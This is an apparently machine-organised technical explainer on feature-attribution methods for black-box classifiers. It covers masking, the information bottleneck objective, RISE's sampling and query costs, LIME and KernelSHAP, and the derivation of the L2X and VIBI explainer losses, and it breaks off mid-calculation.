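# Learned explainers trained with an information bottleneck: feature importances in a single forward pass

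## What is a learned explainer, and what is an information bottleneck?

A learned explainer is a neural network that takes the same input as another model and scores each part of that input by how much it mattered to the other model's prediction. Researchers train the explainer once, over many inputs. Each new explanation then takes one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. The information bottleneck is the principle that a summary of data should keep as little information about the data as possible while retaining whatever helps to predict a second quantity. This principle supplies a training objective for the explainer. In this objective, the summary is the part of the input that stays visible, and the second quantity is the other model's output.

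Papers in this field call the model being explained a black-box model, either because outsiders can only send it inputs and read its outputs, or because people can inspect its weights but can't interpret them. For example, a classifier that estimates the probability that a film review is positive might return 0.90 for "slow start but wonderful acting", and a user might want to know which words produced that number. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the widely used method LIME, calls the general task explaining a prediction, and defines it as giving a person text or pictures that relate parts of the input, such as words or image patches, to the model's prediction.

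Feature attribution is a narrower task that assigns one number to each feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions, and distinguishes it from causal claims about the world. A high score for "wonderful" means that the word contributed strongly to this classifier's prediction for this review, and is not evidence about what makes a film good.

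### Masks, chunks and hidden words

A text classifier receives a word such as "wonderful" as a list of numbers, perhaps a hundred of them, and a score for just one of those numbers would not be useful to a person. Explainers therefore group raw features into chunks that a person can recognise, such as a word, a sentence or a small square of pixels, and give each chunk one score.

A mask sets how much of each chunk stays visible. For the review, the mask z = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) keeps "wonderful" and hides the other four words. The masked input t = x ⊙ z is the input x with each raw feature multiplied by its chunk's mask value. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction in its explainer, VIBI, so a hidden word becomes a row of zeros. A mask can also be soft, with values between 0 and 1.

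Zeros are only one way to hide something. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, catalogue 26 explanation methods that all work by removing features and watching the effect, and the methods disagree about what removal means. Some put in zeros or a default such as grey pixels. Some blur the region, which Covert and colleagues do not count as full removal, since a blurred mountain is still visibly a mountain. Others average the model's output over values the hidden features might have taken. If S is the set of visible features and f the black-box model, one version of that average is

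$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

the output to expect from f when only the features in S are known. Computing it exactly is hard, so some methods train a second network to approximate it. That network is the approximator: it predicts the black-box model's output from the selected features alone.

The choice of filler matters because a filler can itself be evidence. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, point out that painting a region green may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". A half-blanked photograph is also an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's output on it may be a poor guide to how it classifies ordinary photographs.

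Even in a model with two features and no noise, the attribution depends on the reference value. Sarpong and Commey take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, a standard attribution method called Integrated Gradients gives each feature a credit of ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives all the credit to x₂, because only x₂ has changed. Neither result is an error, since each compares the prediction with a different reference. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

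### Querying, optimising, or training once

Sampling-based methods explain the 0.90 by running the classifier on many copies of the review, each with a different random set of words hidden, and assigning more importance to words that were visible when the output was high. RISE is the best-known example for images. These methods need no access to the model's internals, but they require a new batch of queries for every new input.

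Another way is to search for a good mask directly. The search starts with some mask for this one input, computes how well it does on a chosen objective, adjusts it to improve the objective, and repeats. Dabkowski and Gal say this usually takes more than 100 iterations per image. They also found that such masks overfit. Because the search has so much freedom to fit one image, it can settle on a pattern nearly invisible to people that ruins the classifier's prediction without covering anything relevant.

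The remaining option is to train a network to output the mask. This is amortised explanation, so named because one large cost at the start spreads over all later explanations. Dabkowski and Gal built an early version for images. Their masking network receives an image and a class name, and it learns to produce the mask z that minimises

$$L(z) = \lambda_1 TV(z) + \lambda_2 AV(z) - \log f_c(\text{kept}) + \lambda_3 f_c(\text{removed})^{\lambda_4}.$$

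Here f_c is the classifier's probability for class c, "kept" is the image with everything outside the mask replaced, and "removed" is the image with the masked region replaced. The total variation TV(z) sums squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours smooth masks. AV(z) is the average mask value and favours small masks. The last two terms favour masks for which f_c is high on "kept" and low on "removed".

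Dabkowski and Gal trained one such network for each of three classifiers, on 250,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training needed two adjustments. When the network was always given the correct class name, it ignored the name and masked whatever object dominated the picture. So in 30% of cases they supplied a wrong class and applied only the size penalty, which makes an empty mask the best response. They also varied the filler at random, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half, so that the network could not adapt to a single kind of replacement.

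The finished network processed more than a hundred images per second on a standard graphics processor and no longer needed the classifier. Training required both the classifier and its gradients, so the classifier was a black box only in a loose sense. If optimising a single mask takes 100 iterations, each pass through 250,000 training images requires roughly as much classifier computation as optimising masks for 2,500 images individually, so amortisation saves computation when there are many inputs to explain.

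On one test, using a single trained network instead of optimising each mask separately apparently did not reduce quality. Dabkowski and Gal drew a box around each mask and compared it with boxes that people had drawn around the object. For the classifier GoogLeNet, their network failed on 36.9% of images, against 43.1% for masks optimised image by image and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre of every picture. The per-image method optimised a somewhat different objective, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of amortising. The test also measures whether masks land on objects, and a classifier may rely on other parts of the image. In general, a single network for all inputs can miss the mask that a dedicated search would have found for a particular input, and the resulting shortfall is called the amortisation error.

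The size penalty in this loss rules out a mask that keeps the whole image, which would otherwise satisfy the sufficiency requirement. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), a follow-up with a similar masking network, also penalises mask size and roughness to rule out trivial masks. But size is a crude measure of how much an explanation contains, because a pixel of empty sky counts as much as a pixel of a face. The information bottleneck replaces area with a measure of how much information the visible part carries about the input.

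### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity y with probabilities p(y), it is

$$H(y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y),$$

in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the film classifier calls half of all reviews positive, its output has an entropy of 1 bit. If it calls 90% of them positive, the entropy falls to 0.469 bits, since a guess of "positive" will usually be right.

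Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(t;y) = \sum_{t,y} p(t,y) \log_2 \frac{p(t,y)}{p(t)\,p(y)} = H(y) - H(y \mid t).$$

Suppose half the reviews in a collection contain "wonderful" and the other half contain "awful", and t is that one word, with all the others hidden. The classifier labels 90% of the "wonderful" reviews positive and 10% of the "awful" ones. Our uncertainty about its output y is 1 bit before we see the word and 0.469 bits after, whichever word it is. The word therefore removes 0.531 bits, a little over half of the uncertainty, and this reduction is I(t;y).

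The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose seeing "wonderful" moves the probabilities of positive and negative from q = (0.5, 0.5) to p = (0.9, 0.1). The divergence of p from q is then 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits. Swapping p and q gives 0.737 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

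The figure 0.531 reappears because mutual information is the average KL divergence between beliefs after seeing t and beliefs before, and "awful" gives the same figure by symmetry. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) likewise writes the information that a representation holds about the input as the average divergence of p(t|x) from p(t). This form is useful in practice because a neural network can output a distribution p(t|x), and for suitable distributions the divergence from a fixed reference has a simple formula.

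### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from a puzzle about compression. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet for many purposes nothing of importance has gone. For someone who wants to identify the speaker, almost everything has gone. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable, and their proposal was to name that variable and compress everything else. With x for the input, y for the second variable and t for the compressed version, the objective is to maximise

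$$I(t;y) - \beta\, I(x;t).$$

The first term rewards information about y, and the second penalizes information about x. The compression weight β scales the penalty, so a larger β means more compression.

Tishby and colleagues put the weight on the output term, I(t;y), minimising I(x;t) − b·I(t;y), so a large b means little compression. Dividing by −b turns their version into the one above, with β = 1/b. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) notes that Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) moved the weight to the input term, I(x;t), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, the paper that made the objective trainable for neural networks. Both conventions are still in use. *InfoCons* (2025), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, weights the input term, while Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, state the original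 principle with the weight on the output term.

To see the effect of the penalty on information, suppose a full review in the toy collection carries 20 bits and determines the classifier's output exactly. The single word carries 1 bit about the review, since it takes one of two equally likely values.

| Visible part t | I(t;y) | I(x;t) | Score at β = 0.01 | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
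| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| One word | 0.531 | 1 | 0.521 | 0.431 | −0.069 |
| Whole review | 1 | 20 | 0.800 | −1.000 | −11.000 |

When β is close to zero, the best summary is the whole review, which explains nothing. At β = 0.1, the single word scores highest. At β = 0.6, the penalty for even that word outweighs the information it gives about y, so the best summary is blank. A blank is always optimal once β reaches 1. Because t depends on y only through x, I(t;y) can never exceed I(x;t), so no t can score above zero, which is the score of a blank.

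Alemi and colleagues saw both extremes in an experiment on handwritten digits, with the digit's true label as y. As β approached zero, their network stopped adding noise to its internal representation and became almost deterministic. Once β rose above about 0.01, the error rate increased sharply, because the representation held less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the image, too little to tell ten digits apart. They got their best results with β from 0.001 to 0.01, where the representation retained somewhere between 10 and 100 bits. The error rate may have risen so far below β = 1 partly because the training objective uses a computable upper bound on I(x;t), and can therefore penalize the representation for more information than it holds. The useful range of β has to be found by trial.

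### Explaining the output or explaining the label

The objective doesn't specify what y is. Alemi and colleagues wanted a good classifier, so they used the true label. An explainer for an existing model should use that model's output, as Bang and colleagues do. The two choices differ when the model is wrong. In one of Bang and colleagues' examples, the black-box model classified a negative review of a gangster film as positive, and the words their explainer selected include "enjoyable" and "exciting". This selection is wrong as an account of the reviewer's opinion but useful as an account of the model's error.

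Covert and colleagues express the distinction as a choice of loss. Some methods score a set of features by −ℓ(F(x_S), y_true), which favors features that make the prediction correct. Here ℓ is the loss and F(x_S) is the prediction from the visible features. Other methods use −ℓ(F(x_S), f(x)), which favors features that alone reproduce f(x), the model's prediction from the full input.

Even when y is the model's output, mutual information can fail to show which features the model uses. Dabkowski and Gal describe a classifier whose only snowy class is "polar bear", and which may therefore detect snow and ignore the bear. If every snowy picture contains a bear and every bear stands in snow, the bear's pixels predict the classifier's output exactly as well as the snow does. Mutual information cannot separate the two, and an approximator trained on images with only the bear visible would predict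 the output well. Separating them requires running the classifier itself on a bear without snow, which is an out-of-distribution input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, discuss the corresponding dispute for Shapley values, a family of attributions from game theory, and argue that the right treatment of hidden features depends on the application. That seems right here too, since someone debugging the classifier needs to know whether it relies on the snow.

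### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how well an explanation reflects what determines the black-box model's output. People's judgement of an explanation is a poor measure of its fidelity. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a classifier that recognises cars by the road beneath them. A correct explanation would highlight the road, but a test against boxes that people drew around the cars would give it a lower score.

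One alternative is to hide every feature the explainer did not select, predict the class from the rest, and count how often the prediction matches the black-box model's class for the full input. In VIBI and similar methods, the approximator makes this prediction, so the score depends on how accurate the approximator is as well as how good the selection is. The mask values must also be exactly 0 or 1. Training often uses soft masks, and a network can still use information from a word with a mask value of 0.01. Bang and colleagues therefore report "approximator fidelity" with the soft mask and "rationale fidelity" with the hard one.

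Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two measures that query the black-box model directly. Deletion removes features in order of claimed importance, records the model's probability for its original class after each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve. A good explanation ranks the decisive features first, so the probability falls early and a lower area is better. Insertion adds features to an empty input in order of importance, and a higher area is better. Here are two deletion curves for "slow start but wonderful acting", with invented probabilities. The first ranking is "wonderful", "acting", "but", "start", "slow", and the second is the reverse.

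| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "slow" first | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The ranking with "wonderful" on top scores clearly better on deletion. Adding words in one order produces the same partial reviews as removing them in the reverse order, so the insertion curve for that ranking is the second row read from right to left. Its area is 0.88.

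The two measures usually also use different filler on images. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier may label a sharp-edged oval on a plain canvas as a balloon.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It treats deletion as the better measure because the test starts from the real image and stays close to it. However, the test stays close only for the first few steps, since every deletion curve ends at a blank image. Areas under these curves can be compared between papers only if the papers used the same filler, step size and black-box model.

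## How does RISE find important features, and why does it need so many queries?

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) repeatedly hides a random half of an image and runs the black-box model on what remains. It scores each part of the image by the average class probability the model returns when that part is visible. All the computation is in running the model, which the original experiments did thousands of times per image.

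### From random masks to a map

Petsiuk and colleagues start each mask as a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is 1 or 0 with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells so that visible areas fade gradually into hidden ones. Then they crop it to 224 × 224 pixels, the size of the image, at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction. The offset shifts the cell borders from mask to mask, which makes the final map smoother than a grid of 49 blocks.

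Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for masking with a grid instead of switching individual pixels on and off. First, small scattered changes in pixel values can change a classifier's output a lot, much as adversarial noise does. Second, there would be 2^50,176 possible masks, compared with 2^49 for the grid, and a larger space takes more samples to cover.

The next step is to multiply the image x by each mask M_i and record the class probability f(x ⊙ M_i). The score of pixel λ is

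$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

where N is the number of masks and E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5. The product N·E[M] is the number of masks in which the pixel should be visible. If we ignore the blending at the edges, Covert and colleagues show, the formula estimates the mean prediction over the masks that include the pixel.

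Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into four regions, the face, body, grass and sky, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 when all four are hidden. Showing the face adds 0.6, showing the body adds 0.2, and showing the grass or sky adds nothing.

| | Body | Face | Grass | Sky | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mask 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
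| Mask 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Mask 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Score from these four masks** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| **Score from all 16 possible masks** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

With N = 4 and E[M] = 0.5, the divisor is 2, so the face scores (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. The face correctly ranks first. Grass scores 0.4 and sky 0.2, although neither matters, because both masks that showed the sky happened to hide the face. More masks would average out this coincidence. Even with all 16 masks, the irrelevant regions would score 0.5 rather than 0, because that is the average prediction over all masks, so a single RISE score means little until we compare it with the others in the same map.

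### The 2018 results

Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by trial, using 4,000 for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. On ImageNet they compared RISE with LIME, with a sliding window that hides one square at a time, and with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients and activations from inside the network.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
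|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion, so RISE scored best in all four columns, including against a method with access to the network's internals. However, the methods did not all use the same number of samples, and LIME used 1,000 per image.

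The results were more mixed on the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. With VGG16, RISE hit the box 87.3% of the time on the PASCAL VOC photographs, compared with 80.0% for the best competitor. With ResNet50, it reached 88.9% and came third, behind a method called CAM at 90.6% and another at 89.2%. CAM requires access to the network and a particular architecture.

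### Why the error falls so slowly

A RISE score is an average of N independent random terms. If each term has standard deviation σ, their sum has variance Nσ², because the variances of independent terms add. Dividing the sum by N reduces the variance to σ²/N, so the typical error is σ/√N. With σ = 0.2, 4,000 masks give an error of about 0.003. Halving that error takes 16,000 masks, and cutting it to a tenth takes 400,000.

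The terms in RISE's sum can vary much more than this. For the dog's face, a term is 0 when the mask hides the face and 1.4 or 1.8 when the mask shows it, since the formula divides the probability, 0.7 or 0.9, by 0.5. That makes σ about 0.81 and the error at 4,000 masks about 0.013. Most of this error arises because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that show the face, 2,000, when the actual number could easily be 1,970 or 2,040. Dividing by the actual number would reduce the error to about 0.002, because only the variation between 0.7 and 0.9 would remain.

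Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, changed the formula when they applied RISE to Aurora, a neural network that forecasts the weather. A humidity forecast has a large constant part that stays put whichever region they mask. They therefore subtract the average from both the forecast and the mask values, and score each location by

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k (S_k - \bar{S})(M_{k,i} - \bar{M}_i)}{\sum_k (M_{k,i} - \bar{M}_i)^2},$$

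where S_k is the forecast under mask k and M_{k,i} is that mask's value at location i. An irrelevant location now scores about 0, given enough masks. In the dog example the long-run scores become 0.6 for the face, 0.2 for the body and 0 for the other two regions.

Koprolin and colleagues also measured the correlation between two maps made from separate sets of random masks. It averaged about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. This is close to the square-root rule's prediction: if the noise variance in each map shrinks as 1/N, a correlation of 0.06 at 32 masks should rise to about 0.67 at 1,024. By the same arithmetic, a correlation of 0.95 would require more than 9,000 masks.

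For some images, even 32,768 masks are not enough for RISE to produce a stable map. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE three times with that many masks on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the three maps agreed for only 389 of them. The exact number depends on a distance threshold that they took from the peak of a histogram and then checked by eye, but some of the disagreements were large, including one for a picture of several goldfish. With half of that image visible, at least one fish almost always shows, so the classifier's probability stays high under nearly every mask. RISE's sum then mostly reflects how often each pixel happened to be visible. When Brunke and colleagues showed only a tenth of the image at a time, the maps converged, though only near the full 32,768 masks.

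This result is compatible with Petsiuk and colleagues' report that three runs of RISE on ResNet50 gave deletion scores within about 0.0005 of each other. Those scores are averages over a whole dataset, so errors on individual images can cancel. For a user who wants to explain one image, the disagreement between single maps matters more.

Using more masks also cannot correct a bad choice of filler. Brunke and colleagues compared converged maps made with different fillers, and found that the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one filler and its feet with another. They conclude that people should not use the available perturbation methods in practice. That seems too strong for a study of one network, but it is worth repeating their check by running RISE again with new masks, then with a new filler, to see which features stay important.

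Published mask counts vary widely. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) puts the usual requirement in the thousands. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) used 256, compared with 49 model runs for hiding one patch at a time. Better sampling can also help. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) scores each region by how much of the variation in the model's output comes from that region. It achieved a competitive deletion score of 0.151 with 492 queries, about a sixteenth of RISE's 8,000.

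### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP also query the model on masked copies of the input, but they fit a linear model to the answers, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, and use the coefficient φ_i as the score of chunk i. The regression considers all chunks at once, so with enough varied masks it can separate the sky's contribution from the absence of the face. In the dog example, where contributions simply add, five well-chosen masks would recover them exactly. LIME, as *Why Should I Trust You?* defines it, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original and keeps at most K chunks, which for images are patches of similar neighbouring pixels called superpixels. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, drops the limit on chunks and weights a mask with |z| of its d chunks visible by

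$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients are then Shapley values, which are each chunk's contribution to the output, averaged over every order in which the chunks could appear. With four chunks, a mask showing one or three of them has weight 0.25 and a mask showing two has weight 0.125. The empty and full masks have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the black-box model on both. RISE computes only averages and has no such guarantee, but it doesn't need the user to divide the image into a fixed set of chunks.

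### How many queries must any method make?

In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) look for the minimum number of queries that any algorithm would need. They treat the explanation as a message, each masked query as one use of a noisy communication channel, and the explanation method as the decoder.

Suppose k of the d chunks matter and every set of k is equally likely beforehand. Identifying the right set then takes H = log₂ C(d, k) bits, where C(d, k) is the number of possible sets. Let c be the largest number of bits that one query can supply on average, so that T queries supply at most Tc. Karakaya and Ercetin's main theorem concerns what happens when the required rate H/T is greater than c. The probability of naming the wrong set is then at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, so failure becomes almost certain as the problem grows. This holds for every decoder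 and every way of choosing masks, including choosing each mask in light of earlier answers. The minimum number of queries is roughly

$$T > \frac{k}{c}\log_2\frac{d}{k} \quad\text{to find which } k \text{ chunks matter,}$$

$$T > \frac{d}{c}\log_2\frac{B}{\delta} \quad\text{to find all } d \text{ scores,}$$

where the scores lie between −B and B and the user wants them to a precision of δ.

To get numbers from these bounds, we need a value for c. Karakaya and Ercetin model the output as the sum of the visible chunks' contributions plus Gaussian noise. One query then supplies ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits, which is half a bit when the two variances are equal. If 5 of the 49 chunks in RISE's grid matter, there are about 1.9 million possible sets, so H is 20.9 bits and the minimum is 42 queries at half a bit per query. At the same rate, scoring all 49 chunks with B/δ = 100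 takes about 326 bits, or about 650 queries.

They also prove that, with enough queries, a decoder can find the important chunks in this linear model by trying every possible set of k chunks and keeping the best fit. In a simulation with 12 chunks, 2 of which mattered, this exhaustive search began to succeed close to the predicted minimum number of queries. A sparse regression like LIME's needed more queries, and an ordinary regression like KernelSHAP's needed even more.

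Dividing an image into finer chunks raises the minimum number of queries, because there are more sets of chunks to tell apart. Karakaya and Ercetin fixed the budget at 300 queries and divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more superpixels. The recovered map matched the true one well at coarse resolutions, got worse beyond about 150 superpixels, and collapsed as the number neared 300. The model was a simple formula that summed the brightness of the face and added noise, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test it on a real classifier.

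The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real networks. It counts an explanation as wrong if even one chunk is wrong, while a user may be content with four out of five. It also assumes that the noise in each query is independent of the noise in the others. But an ordinary classifier is deterministic, so the "noise" is mostly the part of its behaviour that a linear model cannot fit. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this misfit as Gaussian, which they describe as the worst case for capacity. The true capacity could then be higher and the minimum number of queries lower, so the formulas are better read as scaling laws than as firm minimums for a given network. When Karakaya and Ercetin simulated strong interactions between chunks with no random noise, both regression methods kept making errors however strong the signal was.

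*The Query Channel* covers LIME and KernelSHAP, not RISE, but it has a theorem that applies to every decoder, including RISE's weighted average. The illustrative minimums above are far below RISE's 4,000 or 8,000 queries. Together with the Sobol result, this suggests that much of RISE's query count comes from its simple averaging, and only part from the limits of masked queries.

### What the queries buy

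RISE needs many queries, but it works on any model that accepts an input and returns a number. Brunke and colleagues, who worked at Volkswagen, give the example of a car maker that has to validate a supplier's model without seeing its weights or gradients. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE unchanged to an image-captioning model, using the probability of the next word as the score, and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the same street scene.

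RISE is also useful as a control because it doesn't use the network's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks alongside methods built for particular architectures. If one of those methods does no better than RISE, access to the internals hasn't made its explanations more faithful.

RISE also needs no training set, so it can explain the first input it receives. Sarpong and Commey point out that a learned mask predictor is another model that someone has to validate. RISE adds no such model, and a user can estimate its sampling error by repeating the run and reduce it by using more masks. For some models, though, even one batch of queries takes too much computation. Aurora builds its longer forecasts in six-hour steps, and each mask would have required a full multi-step forecast, so Koprolin and colleagues used gradients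 instead of RISE for Aurora.

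## How does the information bottleneck become a training objective for an explainer?

Unlike RISE, a learned explainer needs training, which requires a loss that can be computed on a batch of inputs and reduced by gradient descent. The bottleneck objective, I(t;y) − β I(x;t), meets neither requirement because computing either term exactly would require the probability of every possible masked input, and choosing k words from a review is a discrete step with no gradient.

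*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, a method that trains on I(t;y) and gets around the all-or-nothing step. L2X has no compression penalty. Bang and colleagues added one in VIBI (2019), and they describe L2X as VIBI with β = 0.

### L2X

The user chooses a number k, and L2X trains an explainer to select the k chunks of the input that carry the most information about the black-box model's output y. If S is the set of selected chunks and x_S is the visible part of the input, the objective is to maximise the mutual information I(x_S; y) with exactly k chunks in S.

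Chen and colleagues prove that the best explainer picks, for each input, the set S with the smallest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid x_S)\right],$$

where the average is over the black-box model's output for the full input. This is the length of the message needed to report the output to someone who has seen only x_S. Suppose the film classifier gives "slow start, wonderful acting" a 0.9 probability of being positive. Suppose also that it calls 90% of reviews with "wonderful" positive, and 50% of reviews with "start". The message then takes 0.33 nats after "wonderful" and 0.69 nats after "start", so "wonderful" is the better choice for k = 1. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits. Papers on neural networks mostly use nats.)

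Since p(y | x_S) is hard to compute for a real classifier, L2X trains an approximator to estimate it. There are 211,876 ways to choose 4 patches out of 49, too many to train a separate approximator for each, so L2X uses a single network for all of them. The network takes an input of the usual size, with the hidden patches set to zero.

To check the selections, Chen and colleagues ran the black-box model on the selected chunks with everything else set to zero. On film reviews, ten words produced the same predicted class as the full review more than 90% of the time. For a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, 4 of the 49 image patches produced the same class as the full image 95.8% of the time.

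Covert and colleagues call the approximator a surrogate because it learns to imitate the black-box model on partial inputs. They point out that L2X maximises mutual information only if the surrogate's predictions equal the true p(y | x_S). *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) gives an interpretation that doesn't need this condition. It treats L2X as fitting a statistical model that selects features, replaces the rest with zeros and predicts a label drawn from the black-box model. Under this interpretation, L2X's objective is a lower bound on the likelihood of those labels.

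### VIBI's explainer and approximator

VIBI keeps the fixed k and the approximator. Bang and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that predicts whether the writer has flu from the sentence "I cough a lot at night". Each of the six words is a chunk of three numbers. With k = 2, the explainer might produce the mask z = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The masked input t = x ⊙ z then contains the three numbers for "cough", the three for "night" and twelve zeros, and the approximator has to predict the classifier's output from t.

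The explainer outputs selection probabilities p₁(x), …, p_d(x), one per chunk, that add up to 1. For handwritten digits, its last layer produces a 7 × 7 grid of log-probabilities, one for each patch of 4 × 4 pixels. For film reviews, Bang and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, as the explainer and a convolutional network as the approximator. The two networks don't have to resemble each other or the black-box model. The approximator also doesn't have to be simple like LIME's linear model, because the explanation consists of the selected chunks rather than the approximator's weights.

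### The loss, line by line

The derivation replaces I(t;y) with a lower bound and I(x;t) with an upper bound. This gives a lower bound on the bottleneck objective, and training raises that bound. Alemi and colleagues had used the same strategy for a classifier's internal representation.

Start with I(t;y). By the definition of mutual information,

$$I(t;y) = H(y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid t)\right].$$

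The approximator supplies a distribution q(y|t) in place of the unknown p(y|t). The error from this substitution is a KL divergence:

$$I(t;y) = H(y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid t)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p(y \mid t)\,\|\,q(y \mid t))\right].$$

For a classifier with a finite number of classes, H(y) can't be negative, and neither can the divergence. Dropping both gives

$$I(t;y) \geq \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid t)\right].$$

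H(y) depends only on the black-box model, which stays fixed, so dropping it doesn't affect training. Dropping the divergence does, because it measures the information a poor approximator misses. If the approximator makes better use of some chunks than others, the explainer will learn to favor those chunks. For example, L2X's approximator for film reviews averages the word vectors, which ignores word order, while the convolutional classifier it imitates processes words three at a time. The approximator may therefore get less information than the classifier from a phrase like "not good at all".

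For I(x;t), Bang and colleagues first note that the input x and the mask z together determine t. So t can't carry more information about x than the pair (x, z) does:

$$I(x;t) \leq I(x;(x,z)) = I(x;z) + H(x \mid z) \leq I(x;z) + H(x).$$

The entropy of the input, H(x), is a constant that training can't change. The remaining quantity, I(x;z), compares the explainer's mask distribution for one input, p(z|x), with the average over all inputs, p(z). That average is hard to compute, so a fixed reference distribution r(z) takes its place. This can only make the divergence larger on average:

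$$I(x;z) \leq \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\right].$$

Putting the two bounds together, dropping the constants and changing the sign gives the loss for one input:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\left[\log q(y \mid x \odot z)\right] + \beta\, D_{KL}(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)).$$

The labels y come from the black-box model's output for the full input, so the prediction term is an ordinary cross-entropy loss with the approximator as the student and the black-box model as the teacher. Setting β to zero reduces the objective to that of L2X.

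Bang and colleagues leave the choice of r(z) open and ask only that the divergence have a convenient formula. The simplest choice is a uniform distribution, which gives each of the d chunks a probability of 1/d. For a single draw, the penalty is then

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \log d - H(p),$$

so it rewards the explainer for spreading its probability over many chunks. The programmer willisk, who re-implemented VIBI, describes the added term in the same way, as one that increases the entropy of the mask distribution, and calls it the only difference from L2X.

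### What the penalty costs

Take "slow start, wonderful acting" again, with k = 1. Suppose the explainer gives "wonderful" a selection probability of 0.7 and each of the other words 0.1. Against a uniform reference of 0.25 per word, the divergence is

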